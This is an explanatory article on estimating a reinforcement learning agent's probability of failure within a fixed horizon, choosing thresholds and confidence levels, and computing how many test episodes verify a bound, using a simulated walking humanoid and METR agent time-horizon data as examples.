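# Estimating a reinforcement learning agent's probability of failure within a time horizon, and using it to decide when to stop training

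## What it means for an agent to fail within a horizon

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, to act. The agent takes an action in an environment, observes the result, receives a numerical reward, and acts again. A training algorithm adjusts the agent along the way so that it collects more reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with prediction tasks such as telling cats from dogs, because an agent's bad decision can change the situations it meets next. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists games, robotics, data-centre cooling, healthcare and the fine-tuning of language models among the uses of reinforcement learning.

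An agent can earn a high average reward, the usual goal of training, and still fail badly on rare occasions. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training runs, it still fell about once in 110,000 runs. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the use. A developer can estimate the probability that the agent fails within a fixed number of steps, set the largest acceptable value, and keep training until tests show that the agent's probability is below it.

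### States, policies and episodes

Our example throughout is *Humanoid*, a simulated two-legged robot from Gymnasium, an open-source library of training environments. Its task is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. Every 0.015 seconds, the agent reads 348 numbers describing the robot's body and sets 17 joint torques.

The *state* is the situation at one moment, which here is roughly the position and velocity of every body part. The *action* is the set of torques. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Some policies always choose the same action in the same state, while others draw it at random from a distribution that depends on the state. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to a failure, a goal or the end of the allotted time. The walking robot's episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds, unless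 it falls first. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode.

Theorists model this as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

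Training changes the policy thousands of times, and engineers save copies, called *checkpoints*, along the way. A failure probability is specific to one checkpoint in one environment, because the next training update produces a different policy with a different chance of failing.

### The failure probability, step by step

Someone has to decide which states count as failures, and the standards for humanoid robots differ. Gymnasium's humanoid task ends the episode when the robot's torso is less than 1 metre or more than 2 metres above the ground. Uesato and colleagues used a minimum head height. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard to train walking policies for a real humanoid, the Unitree G1. Its safe region also limits how far the body may tilt and requires the centre of pressure to stay within the area that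 the feet support. A stumble with a quick recovery can therefore count as a failure under this standard but not under the other two.

With the failure states fixed, the *k*-step failure probability is the probability that the agent reaches one of them within *k* steps. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute it by a recursion. Write P(s, k) for the failure probability from state s with k steps left. Then:

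- P(s, k) = 1 if s is a failure state.
- P(s, k) = 0 if s is not a failure state and k = 0.
- Otherwise, P(s, k) is the average of P(s′, k − 1) over the possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability.

The third line holds because, under a fixed policy, the current state determines the probability of each next state. The risk over k steps is therefore the risk over the remaining k − 1 steps, averaged over the possible next states.

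A robot that can be steady, shaky or fallen illustrates the recursion. Fallen is the failure state. At each step, a steady robot becomes shaky with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays steady. A shaky robot falls with probability 0.1 and otherwise becomes steady again.

| Steps left | Failure probability from steady | Failure probability from shaky |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
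| 3 | 0.00199 | 0.1009 |

With one step left, a steady robot is safe, since it has to become shaky before it can fall. With two steps left, it can become shaky and then fall, which has probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. With three steps left, the recursion gives 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00199. The first term covers the case where the robot stays steady for one step and then has two steps in which to fall. The second covers the case where it becomes shaky on the first step and has two steps left.

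Continuing the recursion to 1,000 steps gives a failure probability of about 0.63 for a robot that starts in the steady state. A robot with a one-in-a-thousand risk over two steps will therefore probably fall during a full 1,000-step episode. To bring the 1,000-step probability just below 0.001, it would have to become shaky at only one step in 100,000, if the chance of falling when shaky stayed the same. A failure probability means little without its *horizon*, the number of steps (H) within which a failure counts.

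The failure probability also depends on the starting state. Bacci and Parker use the worst failure probability over a set of possible starting states, while Uesato and colleagues average over the starting states that the environment produces. The average can be much lower. Suppose one episode in 100 begins with the three-state robot already shaky. Over two steps, the average failure probability is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00199, while the worst case is 0.1. Used alone, "failure probability", or p, means the average, which is the probability that an episode whose starting state is drawn in the usual way reaches a failure state within the horizon.

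You can do the sum by hand for three states, but the humanoid has a continuous range of positions and velocities, so its states can't all be listed in a table. For small control problems with continuous states, Bacci and Parker's MOSAIC algorithm groups states together and proves upper bounds on the probability of failure. Most practitioners run episodes and count failures.

### A better return can come with more falls

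A policy can earn a higher return and still be less safe, as the walking robot's reward shows. The robot earns 5 points for each step on which it is upright, plus 1.25 times its forward speed in metres per second, minus small penalties for large torques and hard contacts. We can compare two hypothetical policies, ignoring the penalties and assuming that falls happen halfway through the episode on average.

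The cautious policy walks at 1 metre per second and falls in one episode in 2,000. It earns 6,250 points for a complete episode and about 6,248 on average. The fast policy walks at 2 metres per second and falls in one episode in 50. It earns 7,500 points for a complete episode and 7,425 on average. An algorithm that maximises return would move from the cautious policy to the fast one, which increases the average return by 19% and multiplies the failure probability by 40. The fast policy would have to fall in a third of its episodes before its average return dropped to that of the cautious one.

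A penalty for falling could fix this, but in this example it would have to exceed about 60,000 points, eight times what the fast policy earns in a perfect episode, for the cautious policy to score higher. That threshold depends on the speeds and fall rates, which nobody knows before training. Mestres and colleagues had the same difficulty in real training runs. On a squatting task for the humanoid, a well-chosen penalty did about as well as their own method, but the right weight varied greatly from task to task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance. On a drone task, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, traded safety for a higher return even though the reward included penalties, and larger penalties made training unstable.

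Agents with similar returns can have different failure rates. When Mestres and colleagues trained the G1 to walk, their method and plain PPO ended with comparable rewards, but their method violated the safety limits far less often.

Most algorithms also *discount* rewards, multiplying a reward t steps in the future by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* introduces the discounted return for tasks without natural episodes, but algorithms commonly use it for episodic tasks too. With γ = 0.99, a fall at step 500 is weighted by 0.0066 from the start of the episode, so the 60,000-point penalty shrinks to about 400. A failure probability, however, weights a fall at step 900 the same as a fall at step 9.

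Uesato and colleagues describe the failure probability as the expected undiscounted return of an adversary that receives a reward of 1 for a failure and nothing otherwise. Methods that learn to predict returns can therefore learn to predict failures. An agent's ordinary return is a poor measure of failure because it also includes thousands of points for speed and uptime, which outweigh the effect of a failure on the total.

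### Counting unsafe steps or unsafe episodes

Researchers who want safety as well as reward often use *constrained* reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises return subject to a limit on some cost. A common cost is the number of steps spent in unsafe states, and the limit applies to its expected value, or average over many episodes. Wachi and colleagues compare this with a limit on the failure probability, which is the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in the episode.

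Two agents can have the same expected number of unsafe steps but very different probabilities of failure. Suppose that one robot leans past its tilt limit for one step in 1 of every 10 episodes, and another leans past it for 100 steps in 1 of every 1,000 episodes. Both average 0.1 unsafe steps per episode, but their failure probabilities are 0.1 and 0.001. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) object in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that an agent under an expected-cost limit may violate safety in every episode, provided that the total stays within the limit.

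The probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, because an episode with any unsafe step adds at least 1 to the count. A limit of 0.001 on the expected count therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most 0.001, but it also rejects some acceptable agents. For example, the second robot above meets a failure threshold of 0.001 exactly, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 100 times the limit.

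If the episode ends at the first failure, as it does when the walking robot falls, the number of failures can only be 0 or 1, so its expected value equals the probability of failure. For tasks that continue after a failure, *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) keeps the two equal by counting only the first entry into the unsafe region. It adds one bit to the state to record whether the agent has already entered that region.

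Mestres and colleagues tried training on the failure probability directly, but learning tended to stall, possibly because each episode yields only a single yes or no. They trained instead on a smoothed, discounted count of unsafe steps, then reported the share of episodes with at least one violation. That seems sensible, but discounting weakens the link between the two measures, and they derive a formula for how much. For a 1,000-step episode and a target of 0.001, it guarantees a failure probability of at most about 0.0017 when the discount factor γ is 0.999. When γ is 0.99, the bound rises above 1 and guarantees nothing. A tighter cost limit restores the guarantee but makes the policy more cautious. The failure probability therefore needs to be measured separately, whatever quantity is used in training.

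### Chance in the world and uncertainty about p

A failure probability describes randomness in the world, which can come from several sources. Gymnasium adds a little random noise to the robot's starting position and velocity. Mestres and colleagues vary the friction and push the robot at random during training. Bacci and Parker model hardware faults, such as a command that fails to execute or executes twice. The policy may also choose its actions at random. Uesato and colleagues write the failure probability as p = E[c(X, Z)], where X is the random start, Z is all the other randomness, c is 1 for an episode with a failure and 0 for one without, and E is the average over X and Z. For a *frozen agent*, one whose policy no longer changes, in a fixed environment, p is a single number that more testing does not change.

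Testers do not know p. They see only a finite set of episodes, and the results depend partly on luck. An agent with p = 0.01 has a 37% chance of getting through 100 test episodes without a fall. Running more episodes reduces the uncertainty about p, but reducing p itself requires a change to the agent or its environment.

The probability that an agent fails is easy to confuse with the probability that a safety guarantee is false, because both are small and sometimes share the same letter. Chen and colleagues use δ for the failure probability they permit. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits an expected cost, averaged over starting states and noise, and proves that every policy selected during learning meets this limit with probability at least 1 − 2δ. That probability is over the randomness of the learning procedure, so 2δ is an upper bound on the chance that the guarantee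 is false.

A full acceptance criterion for the walking robot needs both a threshold on the failure probability and an error level for the test. The horizon is H = 1,000 steps. The *threshold*, p*, is the largest failure probability at which the agent is accepted, set here to 0.001 per episode. With 15-second episodes, an agent at the threshold would fall about once in every four hours of simulated walking. The *error level*, δ, is the permitted probability that the test accepts an agent whose failure probability exceeds the threshold. It is set here to 0.05, which gives a *confidence* of 1 − δ, or 95%. These are round numbers for illustration, and anyone applying the test would have to justify their own horizon and threshold.

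The 95% means that the test passes a robot whose true failure probability is above 0.001 at most 5% of the time. The probability that a robot that passes is safe can differ from 95%, because it also depends on what fraction of the tested robots were unsafe. For example, if all of them were unsafe, that probability is zero.

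## Choosing the horizon and the threshold

The walking robot's acceptance criterion used a horizon of 1,000 steps and a threshold of 0.001. A developer has to choose the two together, because the same robot has a higher failure probability over a longer horizon.

### From risk per step to risk per episode

The *hazard rate* is the probability that the agent fails at the next step, given that it has not failed so far. Suppose it has the same value h at every step. The agent then gets through one step with probability 1 − h and through H steps with probability (1 − h)^H, so its failure probability is

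p = 1 − (1 − h)^H.

With h = 10^-6, p is about 0.001 over 1,000 steps and about 0.01 over 10,000 steps, which is two and a half minutes of walking. It rises to 0.63 over a million steps, or a little more than four hours, and to 0.99995 over ten million. When h × H is small, p is close to h × H. As h × H grows, p approaches 1, so any robot with a constant hazard will eventually fall if it keeps walking.

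A tester who assumes a constant hazard can convert p, measured over H steps, to another horizon H′ with p′ = 1 − (1 − p)^(H′/H). This assumption fails for the three-state robot. Its failure probability from the steady state was 0.001 over two steps, which converts to 0.39 over 1,000 steps, but the true value is 0.63. The converted value is too low because half of the two-step test covered the first step, when a steady robot cannot fall. The hazard is zero on that step, 0.001 on the second and about 0.00099 on every later one.

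### Equal at 1,000 steps, unequal at 10,000

Hazards can also change slowly over a whole episode. A common model for this is the Weibull distribution with time scale s and shape k, in which the probability of surviving to time t is exp(−(t/s)^k). The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls over time if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1.

Here are three hypothetical robots with the same failure probability at 1,000 steps:

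| Hazard | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.5) | 0.00032 | 0.001 | 0.0032 |
| Constant (k = 1) | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Rising (k = 2) | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.095 |

The robot with the decreasing hazard might have trouble only with awkward starting positions, and walk steadily after the first few steps. The one with the increasing hazard might lean a little further with each step, or have motors that overheat. All three robots meet a threshold of 0.001 at 1,000 steps, but by 10,000 steps the one with the increasing hazard is 30 times as likely to have fallen as the one with the decreasing hazard. A tester who assumed a constant hazard would overestimate the risk for the robot with the decreasing hazard by a factor of three, and underestimate it for the one with the increasing hazard by a factor of almost ten.

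The timing of failures within the test gives some indication of whether the hazard is rising or falling. About 71% of the falling-hazard robot's failures come in the first 500 steps, compared with 25% for the rising-hazard robot. But a tester needs a fair number of failures to see the difference, and a good agent rarely fails. Even a clear pattern over the first 1,000 steps gives no evidence about causes of failure that appear later, such as a motor that overheats at step 5,000.

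Testers can also estimate the hazard separately at each step. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for language-model agents in episodes of at most 20 steps. The paper treats the agent ending the episode as the event and fits a separate term for each step, so the hazard can rise and fall. An agent that never ends its episode counts as having survived to step 20, and the estimate does not extend past that step.

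The safest choice of horizon is therefore the length of the job. If the robot will walk for ten minutes at a time, its test episodes should last ten minutes, even if that means running fewer of them. For a robot that works all day, a reasonable horizon is the time between inspections or resets.

Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) use a short horizon for a different reason in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, where they want an agent to avoid danger while it is still learning. Their agent can recognise unsafe states only up to a fixed number of steps away, so they calculate its risk over no more steps than that. They also assume that after its next action the agent will take the actions it believes are safest. This assumption makes sense for choosing the next action, but it can give a lower figure than the failure probability of a policy that keeps pursuing reward. The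 failure probability of that reward-seeking policy is what matters when deciding whether to accept a finished agent.

### Do real agents have a constant hazard?

People have argued publicly about constant hazards using data from METR, a research organisation that tests language-model agents, mainly on software tasks. METR times skilled people on most of its tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

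METR's time horizon is a different quantity from the horizon H. A tester fixes H in advance, as a number of the agent's own steps, and then measures how often the agent fails, whereas METR fixes the success rate and finds the task length at which the agent reaches it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length measures a task's difficulty in human working time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a 16-hour time horizon does not necessarily run for 16 hours.

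Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. This would be true if a long task were a chain of many subtasks and failing any one meant failing the whole task. Agents would then have a half-life, like radioactive atoms. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

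Under this idea, the success rate on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T), where T is the 50% time horizon. This equals 0.8 when t/T = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, so the 80% time horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given the noise.

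A constant hazard fits a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, less well. METR added this model to its chart in May 2026 with a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives its 80% time horizon as 3 hours and 6 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is therefore at most 0.19, whereas a constant hazard would put the 80% horizon above five hours. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks, but a higher 50% figure would only make the ratio smaller.

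The type of curve may explain part of the gap. Before testing Mythos Preview, METR (2026) found that occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten its fitted curves, which lowers the 80% time horizon and raises the 50% one. For recent models, other reasonable curves raised the 80% horizon by up to 100% and cut the 50% horizon by up to 35%. Together, the largest changes would raise a ratio of 0.19 to about 0.6. However, METR also tried four curves on Claude Opus 4.6, the top model at the time, with a rough correction for errors in the human times, and the ratios work out at 0.17 to 0.20. The choice of curve therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

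Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found k below 1 for every model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the most advanced. In February 2026, this led Ord to withdraw the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and conclude that an agent's hazard falls during a task.

The shape matters most at the low failure rates that a safety threshold requires. An agent with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours would reach 99.9% success on tasks that take a person about 83 seconds if k = 1, but only on tasks that take about one second if k = 0.6. We can't tell from METR's data which value is closer to the truth. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit about equally well, and Ord noted that the two curves' 99% time horizons differ by a factor of 20.

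### Why a curve across tasks can mislead

Even a well-measured curve with k below 1 would not show that the hazard falls during any task, because each point on the curve comes from different tasks. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but at each task length its half-life is one hour on half the tasks and 30 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate falls to 80% at about 42 minutes and to 50% at about 3 hours and 38 minutes. The ratio of these times is 0.19, the same as the upper limit for Mythos Preview, although the hazard never changes during a task. The agent fails most of the hard tasks once they last a few hours, so its remaining successes are mostly on easy ones, and further increases in length lower the average success rate more slowly.

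Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) shows that if METR's type of curve has an 80% to 50% ratio below a quarter, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising, depending on how much the tasks differ. The tasks do seem to differ a lot. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

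Running the same task twice can help separate the two effects. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a task twice as to complete one task of double the length. The curve for "both runs succeed" should then be the single-run curve with every task length halved. If the hazard rises during a task, the two curves lie closer together than in the constant case, because two short runs avoid the late part of a long run, where the hazard is highest. If the hazard falls, they lie further apart.

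When Zhao applied this to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For all five leading models in METR's older data release, the comparison pointed to a rising one. The evidence was weaker in the newer release, and when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. The paper is a preprint, and Zhao says AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, though Zhao checked the proofs. The analysis also has to assume that difficulty is distributed the same way at every task length. Reading the result as a hazard within a task requires a further assumption, that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for another hour. This can't be tested with METR's data, because no task appears at two lengths.

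Testing is easier with the walking robot, because every 1,000-step episode contains its own first 100 steps. But the same mixing can still occur across starting positions. A few dangerous starts among many safe ones will make the pooled hazard fall over time, even if the hazard from each start is constant. To check whether mixing explains a falling hazard, a tester can run many episodes from each of several fixed starts.

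### Where a threshold comes from

A developer can set a threshold by comparing costs and benefits. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company that decides one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. If the benefit of a mile is 1, the cost of an accident is 10^8, and the expected net benefit is positive only if the probability of an accident is below 10^-8 per mile. In general, the break-even threshold is the benefit of a successful episode divided by the cost of a failure. An agent exactly at that threshold has no expected net benefit, so a developer who wants some has to set p* lower.

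This method requires putting a price on failure, and the threshold depends on who sets that price. A company that counts only its own repair bills and legal costs will set a looser threshold than one that also counts the full cost of injuries to pedestrians. The method also treats a thousand small accidents as equal to one accident a thousand times as costly, which many people would reject.

Regulators can set a limit for everyone. Under US and European certification guidance for large aeroplanes, each catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability of the order of 10^-9 per flight hour or less. The walking robot's threshold of 0.001 per episode allows a fall about every four hours. To match the aviation figure, it would have to be about 4 × 10^-12 per episode. A simulated fall does no harm, so the robot doesn't need such a low threshold, but the comparison shows that a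 short horizon can make a high hourly failure rate look small.

A developer can also derive the threshold from the number of failures that people will tolerate. With a failure probability of 0.001 per episode, an agent that runs 10,000 episodes a day fails ten times a day on average. For the walking robot, 10,000 episodes is about 42 hours of walking, which two robots working around the clock would exceed in a day. If the operator can accept one fall a year at 10,000 episodes a day, the threshold has to be about 2.7 × 10^-7 per episode. If the fleet then grows tenfold, the same threshold allows ten times as many falls.

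Stricter thresholds take more testing to verify, since the number of failure-free test episodes needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/p*. It would be better to base the threshold on the consequences of failure than on how much testing the developer can do, and to restrict how the agent is used if testing can't verify that it meets the threshold.

### Average or worst case

A threshold also has to specify which starting states it covers. Suppose one robot is certain to fall from one starting position in every thousand and never falls from any other. Another robot falls with probability 0.001 from every position. Both just meet a threshold of 0.001 on the average failure probability. If the threshold applies to the worst starting position instead, the second robot still passes, but the first doesn't, because its failure probability there is 1.

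The average failure probability across starting states is the right figure for predicting how many failures will occur, provided that the agent meets the same mix of starting states in use as in testing. A tester can estimate it easily by drawing starting states in the usual way and counting failures. The average also limits how common high-risk starts can be. If it is 0.001, at most 1% of starts can have a failure probability of 0.1 or more, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.001.

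The worst case matters when starting states are not random. If a customer's hallway always puts the robot in the bad position, the robot will fall every time, even if the average failure rate over all customers is low. Someone who wants the robot to fall can also choose that position. A worst-case limit covers both situations because it holds for any mix of the starting states it includes.

A bound that holds from every starting stance in a set can also be extended to longer horizons. Suppose the failure probability over 1,000 steps is at most 0.001 from each of these stances, and the robot stops after every 1,000 steps and returns to one of them. Over ten such stretches, its failure probability is at most 1 − 0.999^10, or just under 0.01, regardless of how the hazard changes within each stretch. If the developer knew only the average failure probability across the stances, they would also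 have to show that the robot returns to the stances in the same proportions as in the test.

Deciding which starting states to include is difficult. A robot that is already toppling will fall whatever its policy does, so no agent can pass if the set includes that state. Establishing a worst case over continuous starting positions also usually requires a proof, because a tester can try only some of the positions and may miss the worst one.

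Bacci and Parker bound the worst case over a given set of starting states, and also look for the subset from which the failure probability is below the threshold. An operator could then use the agent only from those states. For the robot with one fatal position in a thousand, ruling out that position would reduce the failure probability from 0.001 to zero without further training. Ruling out positions would not help the robot whose risk is the same everywhere.

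## Bounds from test episodes, and how small a probability they can verify

Once a developer has chosen a horizon and a threshold, the simplest test is to run the agent for a set number of episodes and count the failures. The developer must freeze the agent during the test so that the count describes a single policy. Training records are a poor substitute. In *PyDSMC*, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues present a tool for testing agents in Gymnasium environments and compare its results with scores logged during training. The training scores mostly fell outside the 95% confidence intervals from the separate tests, partly because an agent in training explores at random and its policy keeps changing.

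The episodes also have to be independent, so each needs a fresh random start and fresh noise. Simulators generate both from a number called a seed. If a tester runs the same frozen agent a thousand times with the same seed, the result is one episode repeated a thousand times. The tester must also fix the number of episodes, n, before starting, because stopping as soon as the results look good changes the error rates. (Some tests allow for early stopping, and the next section covers them.)

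### When no episode fails

An agent with failure probability p gets through one episode with probability 1 − p, and through n independent episodes with probability (1 − p)^n. Suppose the tester accepts an agent only if all n episodes are free of failures. An agent exactly at the threshold then passes with probability (1 − p*)^n, and any agent above the threshold has a smaller chance. To keep the probability of a false acceptance at or below δ, the tester therefore needs

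(1 − p*)^n ≤ δ, or equivalently n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p*).

For the walking robot, p* is 0.001 and δ is 0.05, so n must be at least 2,994.2. The robot has to complete 2,995 episodes without a fall, which is about 12.5 hours of simulated walking.

When p* is small, ln(1 − p*) is close to −p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. The number of clean episodes needed at 95% confidence is therefore about 3/p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Dividing the threshold by ten multiplies the number of episodes by about ten, whereas raising the confidence from 95% to 99% only increases the robot's test from 2,995 episodes to 4,603, and 99.9% confidence requires 6,905.

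An appendix by Uesato and colleagues wrongly claims that for small p, even 2/p episodes leave a chance above 50% of seeing no failure. The chance is e^(−2), or about 13.5%, by the limit they give just before the claim, which is e^(−c) for c/p episodes. It is 50% after about 0.69/p episodes. The error does not affect their experiments. For the humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes, they correctly calculate that a tester would need more than 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the agent's whole training run.

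### When some episodes fail

If the robot falls once, the tester needs a bound that takes the fall into account. The standard one is the *Clopper-Pearson* bound. For k failures in n episodes, the upper confidence bound U is the solution of

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(n, i) U^i (1 − U)^(n−i) = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n episodes fail. The left-hand side is the probability that an agent with failure probability U has k failures or fewer. An agent with a failure probability above U would produce so few failures less than a fraction δ of the time, so the tester rules out those values. The bound lies below the true failure probability in at most a fraction δ of tests, whatever that probability is. When k = 0, the equation reduces to (1 − U)^n = δ, which is the zero-failure rule again.

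Statistical software can compute U as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. The tester accepts the agent if U is no greater than p*. With one failure, the robot's test has to last about 4,740 episodes for U to fall to 0.001, and with three failures it has to last about 7,750. If the robot fell three times in 5,000 episodes, the tester would not accept it, because U would be about 0.00155, even though the observed share of failures, 0.0006, is well below the threshold.

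A test that allows one failure must be planned that way from the start. A tester who plans 2,995 episodes, sees a failure and then extends the test to 4,740 has given the agent two chances to pass, which raises the probability of a false acceptance above 5%.

Many papers report a two-sided interval, which also has a lower limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes one for the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. The interval divides the permitted error equally between its two limits, so by this method the robot would need 3,688 clean episodes instead of 2,995. Accepting an agent depends only on the upper limit, so the one-sided bound is the better choice.

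The same experiments illustrate that a sample with no failures gives little information about the lower limit on the failure probability. When Nazeri and colleagues made the model's answers less random, they saw no harmful answers, and the lower limit stayed at zero. With more randomness they saw four, and the limits jumped when harmful answers appeared. A robot test with no falls likewise rules out failure probabilities above the bound, but it cannot distinguish a robot that falls once in 10,000 episodes from one that never falls.

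### Why Hoeffding's inequality needs 1.5 million episodes

Researchers in machine learning often use *Hoeffding's inequality* instead. For yes-or-no outcomes, it guarantees that the true failure probability exceeds the observed share of failures by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²). If the tester sees no failures and wants to show that p is at most p*, then ε equals p*, and the test needs

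n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2p*²).

For the robot, this is about 1.5 million failure-free episodes, or 500 times as many as the exact calculation requires for the same claim.

Hoeffding's inequality is valid but ignores how little the results vary when failures are rare. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half and about 0.001 when p is 0.001. The inequality has to hold in both cases, so it allows for the larger variance. This requires more episodes than necessary, and the excess grows as the threshold falls because n scales with 1/p*² instead of 1/p*. At a threshold of one in a million, Hoeffding's inequality requires 1.5 trillion clean episodes, while the exact calculation requires 3 million.

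The difference is much smaller for probabilities near one half. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, compare how many runs the two methods need to estimate an arbitrary probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality needs 18,445 runs, while Clopper-Pearson needs at most 9,701, when half the runs succeed. They recommend Clopper-Pearson and advise against ever using Hoeffding's inequality for probabilities.

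### When a 95% interval is wrong more than 5% of the time

The interval in most introductory textbooks can be far too narrow. It is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share of failures and n is the number of test episodes. This formula assumes that p̂ varies around the true value in a bell curve, which is a good approximation when the test produces many failures and many successes.

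A good agent rarely fails. If it has no failures in the test, p̂ is 0 and the interval has zero width, which would mean that the agent can never fail. A robot whose probability of falling is at the threshold of 0.001 has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a fall, so the interval excludes the true probability in at least 37% of such tests.

The problem remains after one failure. Suppose a tester runs 2,995 episodes and accepts the robot if the top of the textbook interval is below 0.001. With one fall, p̂ is 0.00033 and the top of the interval is 0.00099, so the robot passes. A robot whose true failure probability is exactly 0.001 has at most one fall, and so wrongly passes, in about 20% of such tests, four times the intended 5%.

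Statisticians measure this kind of error by *coverage*, the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true value. Budde and colleagues used 500 runs to estimate the average reward in a small model with a large but rare reward. Their nominal 95% interval had a coverage of only about 39%. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the reward, all 500 runs miss it 61% of the time, and the interval then has zero width and excludes the true average.

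Several improved approximations, including the popular Wilson interval, reach their stated coverage only on average over all probabilities between 0 and 1. That average is of little use for testing safe agents, whose failure probabilities are all near 0. Budde and colleagues call a method *sound* if its coverage never falls below the stated level. They surveyed tools for *statistical model checking*, which means simulating a system many times to estimate, with a stated error, the probability that it satisfies a formal property. Many of the tools used methods that were not sound by default. Of the eight that estimated a probability from a fixed number of runs, five used a sound method by default, and three of those five used the wasteful Hoeffding-type bound.

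Gros and colleagues include the approximate textbook intervals in their tool because researchers use them widely, but they recommend the sound methods for safety-critical applications. The sound methods usually need more runs, but the extra runs are worthwhile when a test produces few or no failures, because the approximate intervals are least reliable then.

### How often a good agent fails the test

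The error level limits false acceptances but not false rejections, so the test can often reject a robot that meets the developer's requirement. A robot with p = 0.0005, half the threshold, passes by completing 2,995 episodes without a fall only 22% of the time. A robot at a tenth of the threshold passes 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a robot would need a failure probability of about 0.000017, almost 60 times lower than the threshold.

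Longer tests that allow some failures treat good agents more fairly. Each row below gives a test that accepts a robot at the threshold no more than 5% of the time:

| Failures allowed | Episodes | Chance of passing at half the threshold | Chance of passing at a tenth of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | about 16,960 | 77% | over 99.9% |

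To give the robot at half the threshold a 90% chance of passing, the tester has to run about 25,500 episodes and allow 17 failures. The best test depends on how good the developer expects the agent to be. If the agent is probably far below the threshold, allowing one failure is well worth the longer test, because 58% more episodes cut the rate of false rejections from 26% to 8%. If it is probably close to the threshold, training it further may take fewer resources than running a test long enough for it to pass reliably.

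Failing the zero-failure test is therefore weak evidence that an agent is unsafe. A developer who trains further after every failed test will sometimes replace an acceptable policy with a worse one.

### How small a threshold can testing verify?

Showing that p is below a threshold takes fewer episodes than measuring p. In n episodes, an agent fails about np times, and chance makes that count vary by about √(np). The relative error of the estimate is therefore about 1/√(np), and at 95% confidence it is within 1.96/√(np). To keep the error within 10%, np must be about 384, so the tester needs about 384/p episodes. The factor of 1.96 comes from the normal approximation, which is reasonable here because the test produces hundreds of failures.

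| Failure probability | Clean episodes to show p is no higher (95%) | The same in simulated walking | Episodes to estimate p within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 2,995 | 12.5 hours | 384,000 |
| 10^-6 | 3 million | 1.4 years | 384 million |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 1,400 years | 384 billion |

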